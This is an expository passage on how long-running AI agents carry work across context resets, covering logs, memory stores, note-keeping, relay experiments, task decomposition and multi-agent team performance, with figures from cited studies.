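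A more complete record is a log of every event, including each command and its result. The service that Anthropic describes only adds to this log and keeps it outside both the context window and the scaffold. If the scaffold crashes, a new copy loads the log and continues from the last event. An earlier version kept the log, the scaffold and the agent's workspace in one container, so a container crash lost the whole session. The separate log also makes compaction less risky, because the agent can reread the events that led up to an action, although it has to know which part of the log to look for.

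Crashes cause more trouble when an agent acts outside its own files. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders parts for a factory. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. *Durable execution* lets such a program survive failures by recording the result of every step that involves the outside world. After a crash, the program restarts from the beginning but skips the completed steps and uses their recorded results.

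If the program crashes after the supplier accepts the order but before recording the result, it will still order the parts again when it restarts. *Agent Loops Need Checkpoints, Not Just Context* (2026) recommends giving each operation its own identification number, so that the supplier's system can recognise the second request as a repeat. It also recommends saving a person's approval as a separate record. If the approval exists only in the chat history, a restarted agent may have only a vague summary from which to work out whether the manager agreed.

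A simple project may not need this engineering. According to Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a task file, and most of what large companies add is recovery, security and monitoring. But recovery is more limited for agents than for ordinary software, because an agent that restarts with the same files but a different summary may choose a different next step. *State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* argues that a system must restore the context the model will work from as well as the saved data.

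### Searchable memory stores

Files and logs eventually become too long to read in full. In *MemGPT* (2023), Packer and colleagues proposed a solution borrowed from operating systems, which keep the data in use in fast main memory and the rest on disk. MemGPT treats the context window as main memory and an outside store as the disk, and the model itself controls what moves between them.

Many other designs have followed. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compares ten systems. The simplest systems split the history into chunks and retrieve those that share words with a query. Others turn each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and retrieve the chunks closest to the query. Mem0 uses a language model to rewrite conversations as short facts and decide whether each one should add to, update or delete an existing memory. Letta, which follows the MemGPT design,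 keeps a small core memory and a larger archive, and the agent reads and writes both with tools. Organising information carefully when storing it can reduce the computation needed for later searches, but it requires many more model calls at the start.

Omri and colleagues find that upkeep is weak or absent in many current systems, so entries accumulate indefinitely. In the payroll project, the store might contain an early entry recording that the database keeps dates as text and a later one recording that another team has converted them. A search for "dates" could return either. Updating the store also takes time. If new sessions arrive faster than the system can process old ones, the system must either make the agent wait or give the agent out-of-date memories.

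Search can also miss facts that a short progress file would show the agent. The agent reads the whole progress file, so it learns about the dates even if it wouldn't have thought to look for them. To find them in a memory store, it needs a query, and an agent that doesn't know about the problem has little reason to search. It makes sense to put the few facts that affect everything in a short file and leave the rest in the store.

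### Training models to keep notes

In all these designs, engineers decide how the agent should keep notes. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) instead trained small models to keep better notes. They built four sets of tasks that require the agent to use information from before its context was last cleared. In Shop, the agent makes a series of related purchases over six sessions; in Coding, it repairs software; in DeepResearch, it gathers evidence through many searches; and in AutoResearch, it improves a machine-learning program through repeated experiments. The agent can use a folder of files that survives each clearing. Before its context is cleared, it must write a short file from which to continue, and it can also keep other notes.

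The model received a reward for completing the task, with no separate reward for good notes. After 12,800 training runs, a version of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters completed 54.4% of 512 test tasks, up from 17.4% before training. The same model trained to use compaction reached 48.0%. Adding Mem0 to the untrained model raised its score only to 19.7%, so access to a memory system made little difference by itself. Training with six special memory tools gave 25.3%, and the model almost never tried to use them. Luo and colleagues think files work better because models have already learned ordinary file commands from code in their original training data.

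The researchers tested whether the notes mattered by altering them the first time the context was replaced. Average success fell by 14.1 percentage points when they blanked the notes and by 11.5 when they substituted notes from a different task. The notes helped, but even the runs with blank notes did far better than the untrained model, so most of the improvement must have come from something else. Shop accounts for more than half of the average gain. In the researchers' second paper, which changed the tool format and the rewards, the untrained model scored 77.3% on Shop instead of 11.6%. Much of the original gain on Shop may therefore have come from learning the format.

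*Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence about the notes. It dropped DeepResearch and added website building and office work with business documents. When the context fills up, the system clears everything except the location of the file the agent has written. The small model learns from a larger one, which scores every token the small model writes, including those in its notes. The success rate across the five sets of tasks rose from 45.3% to 64.6%. The best rival memory method trained the same way reached 51.8%, and the method from the first paper reached 54.2%.

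Most of this gain disappeared when Luo and colleagues left the text of the notes out of the training signal. Leaving out the same number of random tokens lowered the score by only 1.3 points, so the improvement depended on learning what to write. It also carried over to other tests, with the 4-billion-parameter model gaining 6.9 points on both Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of software tasks. The largest model they trained had 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the strongest models would gain.

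### What memory makes possible in principle

There is also a theoretical reason why a short context need not limit the length of a project. A deterministic model that can read only a limited amount of text has a limited number of possible inputs, and so of possible responses. This makes it a *finite automaton*, a machine that cannot solve some simple problems if the input can be arbitrarily long. For example, it cannot check whether every opening bracket in a text of any length has a matching closing bracket, because it cannot count beyond a fixed number.

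An unlimited memory that the machine can read and change removes this restriction. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), Schuurmans showed this with the language model Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without changing its weights. A simple outside program fetched prompts from a memory, gave them to the model and stored its answers. Together, the program and the model simulated a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given the right program and enough time and memory. This Turing machine had only 15 internal states and two symbols, so at each step the model only had to answer one of a small set of simple questions.

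This result means that seeing little text in each model call doesn't by itself rule out a long computation, but it doesn't show that an agent would complete one in practice. The proof needs every answer to be exactly right, and a universal Turing machine this small takes a huge number of steps for even modest calculations, so even a tiny error rate would ruin most runs. Somebody also has to come up with the program that the machine follows. The machine's rules then determine exactly what to write at each step, whereas an agent on a real project has to decide for itself what its successor will need to know.

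### What saved state does not repair

Reasons are easy to omit because they seem obvious to the agent that has just discovered them. Suppose the payroll agent leaves slow code in place because the faster version gives wrong results for employees who changed jobs mid-month. If it doesn't record this, a later episode may switch to the faster version and bring the error back. People who take over a colleague's work have the same difficulty, though they can sometimes ask the colleague. An agent can check the full log if one exists, but it first has to suspect that the slow code is there for a reason.

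A false note can be more harmful than a missing one. If an agent wrongly records that a test fails because of a faulty server, its successors may ignore the test for the rest of the project. Each new summary may repeat the mistake and omit the evidence against it. The experiment in which Luo and colleagues swapped in notes from another task reveals little about this danger, because such notes are often easy to recognise as irrelevant. A correct note can also mislead. For a time, Mishra-Sharma's agent tested its software at only one setting of the physical parameters. An accuracy figure it recorded then could have been true and still have made a later session too confident in the program.

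These losses change the earlier calculation about cutting a project into pieces. With a 10-hour horizon and a verifier that catches 99% of bad work, a 100-hour project had a 91% chance of success in ten pieces and 93% in a hundred. Suppose each handoff also has a 2% chance of losing or corrupting a fact in a way that ruins the project. Ten pieces need nine handoffs, which lowers the chance of success to 75%. A hundred pieces need 99, which lowers it to 13%. The 2% is only an illustration, but losses of this kind make very short episodes a poor choice unless the work needs almost no shared knowledge.

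Notes can also go out of date before another agent reads them. In Prakash's example, the supplier may raise the price after the agent has placed the order. Durable execution preserves the old price because it is designed to record what happened. *Agent Loops Need Checkpoints, Not Just Context* therefore recommends that an agent recheck its assumptions after a restart, before it next changes anything. For the factory, that means looking up the current price and whether the parts are still needed. Without that check, the factory could receive parts it no longer wants, even if the safeguards against duplicate orders work.

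## Whether long projects can be cut into short pieces

Notes and saved files can carry a project from one episode to the next only if each piece of the project fits inside an episode. Some people expect nearly every project to meet this condition once episodes are long enough. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that above some time horizon T, an *orchestrator* (an agent that divides a project and hands out the parts) should be able to cut a project of any length into T-hour pieces. The commenter guessed, with little confidence, that eight hours would be enough for most tasks. Time horizons would then "just go vertical", at least for well-specified work that doesn't need much computing.

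### Why longer projects may be easier to divide

Cotra makes a more detailed case in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that longer projects are easier to divide. Debugging one failing test takes about an hour, and it would go badly if one person added a print statement, another read the error message and a third changed the code, because each action depends on everything before it. A simple browser game takes about a day to write. It has separate parts, but whoever writes the game logic keeps needing to know how the graphics work. On a month-long project, a team can write a design document, list the jobs and have one person build a shop's checkout while another builds the inventory panel. Teams nearly always divide projects of several person-years this way.

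Cotra therefore suspects that very few tasks intrinsically take a year. Many large software projects may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks, like METR's thousand one-hour mathematics problems. A mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year might be an exception. In the extreme version of this view, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. Manager agents would spend their working week dividing up the project, and worker agents would do the pieces. All of them would keep records good enough that no single agent would need to understand the whole project.

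Cotra doubts that cutting long projects into short pieces would fully work. People on a project benefit from a sense of the bigger picture that task lists don't capture. Dividing a six-month project into tasks that people could do without this sense might take two months. But AI agents cost little to run and can keep doing tedious work, so they can write far more documentation than human teams do.

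Two months is about 330 working hours, four times the 80-hour threshold, so the orchestrator would have to divide the planning as well. Suppose planning always takes a third as long as the work it organises. A 1,000-hour project then needs 333 hours of planning. That planning needs 111 hours of planning, which in turn needs 37. An agent with an 80-hour horizon could start with those 37 hours and work upwards. But planning may be harder to divide than the work, because a planner has to weigh the parts against one another. The limit would then depend on the longest piece of planning that can't be divided.

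A colleague of Cotra's at METR has proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need, rather than the time one person would. The two are similar for the tasks METR has used, which ran up to about 20 hours, but they could diverge quickly for longer tasks. If a project takes one person a year and a team three weeks, an agent that can do three-week tasks might be close to completing the whole project. In that case, horizons measured in one person's time should soon start to grow faster than exponentially.

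METR's measurements can't show whether long projects can be cut into short pieces. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are self-contained, while most tasks that take people months require collaboration. An agent with a three-year horizon might match an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might do the employee's whole job alone. The tests don't distinguish these cases because none of the tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person.

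### What people learn while doing the pieces

Steve Newman, who co-created the program that became Google Docs, argues against the view that long projects can be cut into short pieces in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*. An engineer who finishes part of a project has some code and a slightly better understanding of the problem. The engineer may have found a handy way to test the program or noticed something about the data. Twenty such insights from different parts of the project, some of them tiny, can eventually lead someone to rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent does each part and then forgets it, nobody puts the insights together.

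Good notes solve part of this problem, since an agent can easily write down a useful way to test the program. Small insights are harder to pass on because no single one seems worth recording. Suppose one episode of the payroll project finds an employee with two start dates, another finds a duplicated staff number and a third finds an unexplained negative balance. Each agent works around the oddity it finds. A person who had seen all three might realise that the old database combines the records of two companies, and that the new one needs a different design. Even a full log wouldn't help unless an agent looked for the pattern.

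Newman also argues that large projects need skills that small ones don't teach. Writely, the first version of Google Docs, took three people about four months. They could keep the whole system in their heads, and they dealt with problems as they came up. Newman's later company, Scalyr, spent ten years and roughly 100 person-years building a system that searched huge volumes of log data. Its engineers had to study many separate failures to find one change that would prevent a whole category of them. When the largest customer left, the company spent months choosing a new direction, then planned several years of work in steps small enough for the team to handle. Newman thinks the skills that built Writely would have been utterly inadequate for this, so an agent that can manage a one-year project may still fail at a much larger one.

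On this view, full automation of software engineering requires agents that can lead projects of 100 person-years. Newman calculated that this was about 16 doublings beyond the two-hour horizons of the time. At seven months per doubling, agents would reach that level around 2035. Faisal reports a horizon of one work week and a doubling time of 3.6 months for late 2026. That leaves about 12 doublings, which would take until mid-2030 if that pace held.

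Scalyr also partly supports Cotra's side, because dozens of engineers did the 100 person-years of work in parts. But the people who chose those parts had years of experience with the system, so the disagreement is largely about whether written records can replace that experience. The answer may depend on the field. A reader who does research on language models replied to Newman that the average project in that field lasts three or four months, and that even most of the famous longer ones are highly decomposable.

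### Relay experiments with people

Researchers tried very short working periods on people before AI agents could do such work. The research organisation Ought called the idea *factored cognition*, which means solving a hard problem through many small contributions from people who mostly don't know the big picture. Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks the reader to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question, with help from up to 100 fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes and, in a further step, 100 copies of its own. With three levels of copies, the total is about 250,000 hours of work, slightly more than went into Scalyr, though nobody works for longer than 15 minutes. Ought wanted to find out which problems such a system could solve.

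In 2017, Buck Shlegeris proposed a game called relay programming that tests a simpler version of this question. The first player receives a hard programming problem by email, works on it for ten minutes, and then writes an email for the next player, who does the same. This continues with new players until someone solves the problem. One suggested problem was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes. Shlegeris expected to make little progress on it in ten minutes but was 75% confident that he could solve it alone in five hours. Players could keep a list of tasks at the top of the email, such as investigating three approaches and then comparing the summaries.

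The proposal had no players or results yet, only guesses about how much longer the work would take. Shlegeris thought that building the visible part of a web application in ten-minute turns would take less than twice as long as usual, because the next step is often obvious. Translating a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French without translation tools seemed impossible to him in ten-minute turns, however many copies of himself took part. A person who doesn't know French would have to learn some, and that learning is hard to pass on in an email.

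Ought ran the game from September to November 2018, using mathematical programming puzzles from the website Project Euler. Players shared a document for notes and an editor for code, and the website checked their answers. Ought reported that 98 people signed up and made 281 ten-minute attempts on 40 problems, about 47 hours of work, and solved four of them. A later write-up of the relay experiment gives slightly different totals of 103 players and 48 hours. It estimates that one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

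The relay used almost 12 hours of work for each problem solved, but that includes time spent on the 36 unsolved ones. The average problem received only about 70 minutes of work, which might not have been enough for one person either. Some players couldn't have solved the problems alone, and there was no controlled comparison. The later write-up therefore concludes only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person.

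The way the attempts failed is more informative than the success rate. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a mistake in one line of code survived to the end because nobody could find it in a ten-minute turn. One player recalled spending a whole turn reading the ten-page document they were given. Turns went better when an earlier player had left a clear next step. In one problem, the notes called for a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

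Ought found that it helped when players spent part of a turn simplifying the notes for the next player, wrote tests for parts of the problem and kept a list of good next steps. Players typically needed several turns to get used to this, because they had to stop trying to make as much progress as possible themselves.

In another set of experiments, people split up reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each participant worked on one small part of a question in a program called Mosaic, usually for 90 seconds, and could pass sub-questions to others. There were seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten participants. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours of work when split up, and the groups finished only a few of the questions they tried. Ought believed the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably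 with more practice and time. It also thought the strict time limits had made the work unnecessarily frantic.

These losses come from extremely short turns. Someone who needs ten minutes to understand a problem gets nothing done in a ten-minute turn but loses very little of a two-week one. People also read much more slowly than language models, so the results are a poor guide to how much agents lose when their episodes contain hours or days of human-equivalent work.

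### The decomposed time horizon

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt argued that agents have far longer horizons on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to check and require no new ideas than on METR's tasks. Based partly on his own trials, he tentatively put the 50% horizon on such tasks between a month and several years, around 20 times as long as on METR's. An agent can write tests and then keep improving its program against them, so it has many chances to correct a bad decision.

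A commenter on the post objected that one person's working time is a misleading measure if an agent can use a huge amount of computing. The commenter suggested imagining a project with an unlimited supply of people, each of whom leaves after T hours. The *decomposed time horizon* is the shortest T at which such a relay could match the AI.

A relay of people who each stayed a few days could recreate an existing program that comes with a full set of tests, even if the whole job would take one person a year. Each new person can choose one failing test, run the original program to see what should happen, and change the code until that test passes without breaking the others. A few days might be enough to learn this routine and make reliable progress. Searching for security flaws also suits a relay, because different people can look in different places and then follow up the best leads.

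The commenter thought Greenblatt's examples might therefore need a horizon of only a few days or a week, rather than months or a year. A relay of newcomers would probably make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover, and its code would be hard to maintain. The commenter saw roughly the same faults in software AI had recreated. This is some evidence that the agents' successes came from work that is easy to hand over.

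Greenblatt agreed that the horizon might well be only a few days on this measure, but wanted to limit the total labour allowed. Without a limit, even a blind search can look like a short task. For example, a relay of people working ten-second turns could open a safe with a six-digit code by trying all million combinations, which would take about 2,800 hours of labour. Greenblatt therefore suggested a more precise definition, under which an AI with a decomposed horizon of one week has a 50% chance of matching a team whose members are each replaced after a week. The team may use up to about 100 times the labour the task would normally need.

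The problems in Ought's experiment took one person 20 to 90 minutes, so this limit would have allowed a relay 33 to 150 hours on each. The relays used less than an hour and a quarter per problem on average. The low success rate therefore doesn't show that a ten-minute relay would fail with the full amount of labour, though the 41-player chain shows that extra turns don't help much if nobody can find the mistake.

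Greenblatt also pointed out that a relay of people may be a poor comparison for AI. Agents are already extremely good at understanding a complicated situation from a reasonably clear written account, and they may soon be better than people at leaving notes for one another. A chain of agents could then succeed where a human relay with the same turn length would waste most of its time. One alternative is to measure the ordinary time horizon separately for each kind of task.

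Greenblatt thought an AI with a decomposed horizon of about a week could speed up AI research a lot, while an ordinary one-week horizon would matter much less. The commenter agreed that the effects could be large, but expected progress to be concentrated in work that is easy to divide, and expected people to stay closely involved for longer.

Whether a software project can be cut into short pieces depends heavily on the kind of software. According to Redwood Research, a lot of software is a large number of things that need doing, so agents can improve it bit by bit. Programs that run many processes at once or are built around difficult algorithms are much harder to develop this way, and tasks that need clever ideas are also harder.

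### How much catching up a chain can afford

A simple model shows when the cost of handing over work becomes a limit. The numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose an episode allows c hours of work by the human measure, and the agent needs r of them to catch up on the project. The share left for new work is

$$\frac{c-r}{c}$$

With c = 10 and r = 2, 80% of each episode is useful, and a project with 100 hours of new work takes 125 hours. With r = 9.5, only 5% is useful, and the same project takes 2,000 hours. At r = 10 the project stops, because every agent runs out of episode time just as it is ready to begin new work. The player with the ten-page document was in this position.

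As long as r stays below c, catching up means a project needs more episodes but doesn't limit its length. A limit appears only if r grows with the project until it reaches c. Suppose an agent needs three minutes of reading for every hour of work already done. With ten-hour episodes, the project reaches 100 hours of completed work after 14 episodes and 180 after 45, but it never gets past 200. If each agent instead needs only a fixed-length summary and the few files relevant to its own piece, r stays constant and there is no limit.

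Many projects probably fall between these cases. If the catch-up time r is one hour for a 100-hour project and grows by half an hour each time the project doubles in length, it reaches ten hours only after 18 doublings. The project would then contain 26 million hours of work, or about 13,000 person-years. The model still implies a limit in this case, but hardly any project would come near it.

Some evidence suggests that catching up can take a long time. In Kwa and colleagues' study, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If lack of familiarity fully explains the difference, the contractors spent 80% to 94% of their time making up for it. An agent that starts from nothing might then achieve in a ten-hour episode what a maintainer does in half an hour to two hours. Good notes could recover some of the difference, and agents may need less time to read them than people would.

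### Keeping pieces separate

The best way to keep r from growing is to design the project so that an agent can ignore most of it. In the payroll project, an agent that converts file thirty-five needs the rules for dates and names and a description of the functions the file uses. It doesn't need to read the first thirty-four files, and if the description is accurate, it can use the functions without knowing how they work inside.

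Formal mathematics can be split into pieces unusually cleanly. Putera quotes an account of a team of agents that translated a proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The team succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements, which the agents used to decide what to prove next. Statements and proofs are in separate files, and each statement has a plain-language description so that agents can find and reuse it. The agents finished in a little under two weeks. According to the account, the graph reduced the effects of memory loss, but the platform also made Lean run faster, so it's unclear how much the design contributed by itself.

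An agent that uses a theorem in Lean needs only the statement, because the computer has already checked the proof. Most software has weaker guarantees. A function can pass its tests and still behave unexpectedly in rare cases, and an agent that hits such a case has to read the function's code. Separation also fails when a discovery changes the boundaries between the pieces. If the payroll database turns out to combine two companies' records, an agent has to reconsider many files at once, and the catch-up time for that episode could be much longer than for any before it.

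### How many pieces to use

Even if catch-up time stays constant, the length of the pieces matters. Short pieces waste time on repeated reading, while long ones fail more often. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate and a 50% horizon of T hours. It spends r hours catching up and w hours on new work in each episode, and a perfect verifier rejects every failed piece. Reading carries the same risk per hour as other work. A project with W hours of new work then takes, on average,

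$$W\cdot\frac{r+w}{w}\cdot 2^{(r+w)/T}$$

hours including failed attempts. The total is lowest when w(w + r) = rT / ln 2. If r is small, the best length for a piece is about 1.2√(rT), so an agent with a horizon a hundred times as long should work in pieces only about ten times as long. The table gives the results for 100 hours of new work and a 10-hour horizon.

| Catch-up time per episode | Best amount of new work per piece | Number of pieces | Total hours, including failed attempts |
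|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 1.2 hours | 87 | 119 |
| 1 hour | 3.3 hours | 30 | 176 |
| 2 hours | 4.5 hours | 22 | 227 |
| 5 hours | 6.4 hours | 16 | 393 |

All these totals are small compared with the roughly 100,000 hours the project would take undivided. Dividing the project is well worth doing even if catching up takes half a working day each time, provided that it can be divided and a verifier can recognise good pieces.

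One published back-of-the-envelope estimate reaches a similar conclusion about cost. It assumes an agent with a five-hour horizon and Ord's constant failure rate, and a person who costs $150 an hour. The agent needs about 28 attempts on average to complete a 24-hour task, which costs 4.3 times as much as the person. Cutting the task into four to eight pieces of three to six hours each is usually best, and reduces the cost to one to two times the person's. By the same figures, an agent does a single two-hour task for about a third of what a person costs, so twelve of them would also cost about a third as much if splitting the work were free. Most of the remaining cost must therefore come from dividing the work and putting it back together.

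The author revised the estimate after comments from Ord, and five hours is now far below the horizons of the best agents. The original calculation implied that essentially all office work would become affordable for agents at a horizon of 40 hours, about what Faisal reports for recent models on METR's tasks. But office work is often harder to check than those tasks, and the calculation counts an agent's cost only until it succeeds, which leaves out the work of recognising the successful attempt.

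## Dividing work among many instances at once

The 100-hour project in the last example took one agent 176 hours when it worked through 30 pieces in turn, including an hour of catching up per episode and the time spent on failed attempts. If no piece depends on another, 30 instances can take one each, and the project is finished when the last instance succeeds. Each attempt lasts 4.3 hours and fails about a quarter of the time, so this takes about 15 hours on average.

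Instances can also check one another's work, and extra ones can make separate attempts at the same piece. With five instances on every piece and a perfect verifier, the project has a 97% chance of finishing within 4.3 hours, provided that attempts fail independently. This takes 650 hours of labour instead of 176.

Adding instances doesn't help with a piece that none of them can do, or with a step that must wait for the result of an earlier one. If the 30 pieces had to be done one after another, 30 instances would take as long as one.

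### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967 for machines with several processors. If instances can do a share f of the work side by side, and the rest has to happen in order, n instances finish the job faster than one by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + \frac{f}{n}}$$

Suppose 90 hours of a 100-hour job can be split among instances and the other 10 can't. A hundred instances would do the split part in 54 minutes, but the whole job would still take 10.9 hours, about nine times faster than one instance. A million instances would take just over 10 hours.

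| Share of the work that instances can do side by side | Speedup with 10 instances | With 100 instances | With unlimited instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The formula leaves out the time spent on coordination. If each instance in the 100-hour job adds six minutes of assigning and merging that can't be done in parallel, the job is fastest with 30 instances, at 16 hours. With 100 instances, it takes 21 hours. Coordination time grows even faster if every instance has to communicate with every other, since 10 instances make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950.

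In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each job consisted of 20 small programming tasks, and the researchers varied how many depended on earlier ones. When they assigned the tasks in advance, teams gained most on jobs that were 90% parallel and almost nothing on jobs that were mostly serial. The typical speedup on the highly parallel jobs was about 2.2, compared with the law's limit of 3.6 for a team of five. On the serial jobs, teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent, on average, and finished 1.13 times as fast.

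The best team size depends on the task and the model. In the application-building tasks of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Larger teams used more tokens both per agent and in total.

### An organiser with subagents

In the most common arrangement, one agent, the organiser, plans the work and others carry it out. For the payroll program, the organiser would first read a few files, notice the oddity about the dates and write down a rule for it. It would then divide the sixty files into ten groups and start ten subagents, each with its own context window and its own copy of the code. The subagents would convert their files and report back briefly. The organiser would then merge the changes, run the tests on the whole program and assign any repairs.

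The organiser holds the overall plan. Its context stays fairly empty because the subagents read the files and return only their findings, so the system can handle far more text than fits in one context window. But everything important has to pass through the organiser. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that if one subagent finds something that affects another's work, the organiser has to recognise the connection and pass the information on, and details often disappear after several relays. Merging the findings, like planning, has to be short enough for the organiser to do reliably.

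### Equal workers with a shared list

In the second arrangement, agents pick tasks from a list instead of receiving instructions. Each payroll agent looks for an unclaimed file, marks it as its own, converts it, merges the result and returns for another. Faster agents take more files, so no agent waits long for a slow one. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment, the slowest agent in a round finished 1.4 seconds later than the average when agents chose their own tasks, and 2.6 seconds later when assignments were fixed.

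The overall plan exists only in the task list, and possibly in no agent's context. This works well if whoever wrote the list understood the project, but badly if the agents have to discover the structure as they go. When Mieczkowski and colleagues let agents claim their own tasks, the median team worked at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times for teams with assigned tasks. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Agents edited the same file at once, overwrote teammates' files, and started tasks before the ones they depended on were finished.

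The software company Cursor had similar trouble with its long-running coding agents, as Osmani recounts. It first let equal agents write to shared files, with locks to keep two of them from changing the same file. The locks slowed the agents down, and they became cautious and avoided committing to anything. Cursor then removed the locks and rejected a change if the file had changed in the meantime. This removed the delay but left the coordination problem. Its third design has planners that explore the code and create tasks, workers that do the tasks without consulting one another, and judges that decide when a round is finished. Planners can start further planners for parts of the project, so planning happens at several levels.

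### A population of scored programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, needs even less planning. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a second program that scores any version automatically. The system then repeats a short cycle:

1. It picks an earlier program from a store, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them in a prompt with their scores and asks a language model for a change.
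3. It runs the changed program and scores it.
4. It adds promising versions to the store, where later cycles can build on them.

Many cycles can run at once, each with a model call that receives no information about the others. AlphaEvolve used this method to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969 requires.

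The scoring program contains the goal and the store contains the progress, so no agent has to hold a plan. The project can therefore run for weeks on episodes that last minutes, and a failed episode sets it back very little. But this only works if someone can write the scoring program and if a series of small improvements can lead to a useful result. Amdahl's law also applies. If the best program is fifty successive improvements away from the first, the search needs at least fifty sequential rounds, however many versions it tries in each.

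### Comparisons of teams with single agents

Much of the enthusiasm for teams of agents dates from June 2025, when Anthropic described the Research feature of its Claude assistant in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 started three to five Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, which searched the web in parallel. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the main result, that the team scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on the company's internal research test. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team found them by dividing up the companies, while the single agent's slow search failed.

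The comparison didn't control for the number of tokens used. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team of agents about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A good part of the team's advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens.

In the Google study *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this difference by giving teams and single agents the same computing budget. The 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of models, tasks and arrangements. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that never communicate, agents under an organiser, agents that debate as equals, and a mixture of the last two. On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the gap varied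 greatly between tasks.

| Test | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Software repairs | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The financial questions divided naturally, with one agent reading company filings while another read the news. The crafting tasks had no such natural division. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the object. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and had little budget left to craft the wall.

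The study's best-known rule, that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time, is rough. On a test of office tasks, debating teams improved on a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. The rule is also based on a statistical interaction between single-agent success and team size, which is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for having only six tests. Another often-repeated figure, that agents working without communication amplify errors 17.2 times, is an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures. Such teams failed on only about 1.2 times as many tasks as single agents.

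These budgets were tiny by current standards. Kim and colleagues allowed an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, roughly 3,600 words, so each agent in a team of four had fewer than a thousand words for thinking and communicating. Their finding that teams run short of capacity beyond three or four agents may not apply to projects that use millions of tokens.

*Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six team designs with a matched single agent on ten tests, using GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025. On average, at most one design beat the single agent, and the other five trailed it by 2.6 to 11.3 points. In a separate comparison, Lin used GAIA, a test of questions that need web search and other tools, to evaluate a system that devised its workflow as it ran. The system scored 66.7%, more than 20 points above the best fixed team that didn't use Claude, though differences between the models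 may account for part of the gap.

In *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), Vals AI had two recent models, OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, build 50 web applications. It ran each model alone and in a team with up to five subagents at a time, at two levels of reasoning effort. Other agents then clicked through the finished applications.

| Model and effort | Single agent: score, cost, time | Team: score, cost, time |
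|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22, 12 min | 84.9%, $3.07, 12 min |
| Sol, maximum | 89.0%, $4.82, 38 min | 90.4%, $8.54, 28 min |
| Opus, medium | 91.5%, $4.08, 20 min | 91.2%, $9.10, 27 min |
| Opus, maximum | 89.8%, $23.77, 75 min | 93.2%, $122, 174 min |

Only the first team's gain was statistically significant, and each setup ran only once. Costs differed, but the two single-agent results for Sol allow a rough correction. Linear interpolation between them gives a score of about 83.5% at $3.07, close to the team's 84.9%. So for Sol, spending on a team improved quality about as much as spending the same amount on more thinking, though a team at maximum effort saved ten minutes.

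Most of the extra cost came from rereading, because every subagent has its own context and each model call sends that context again. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that a team usually uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks.

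None of these tests is long enough to settle what teams add to a project lasting weeks or months. A single agent could finish every application in the Vals AI test in little more than an hour, so the team never did anything that one agent couldn't do alone.

### Conflicting work

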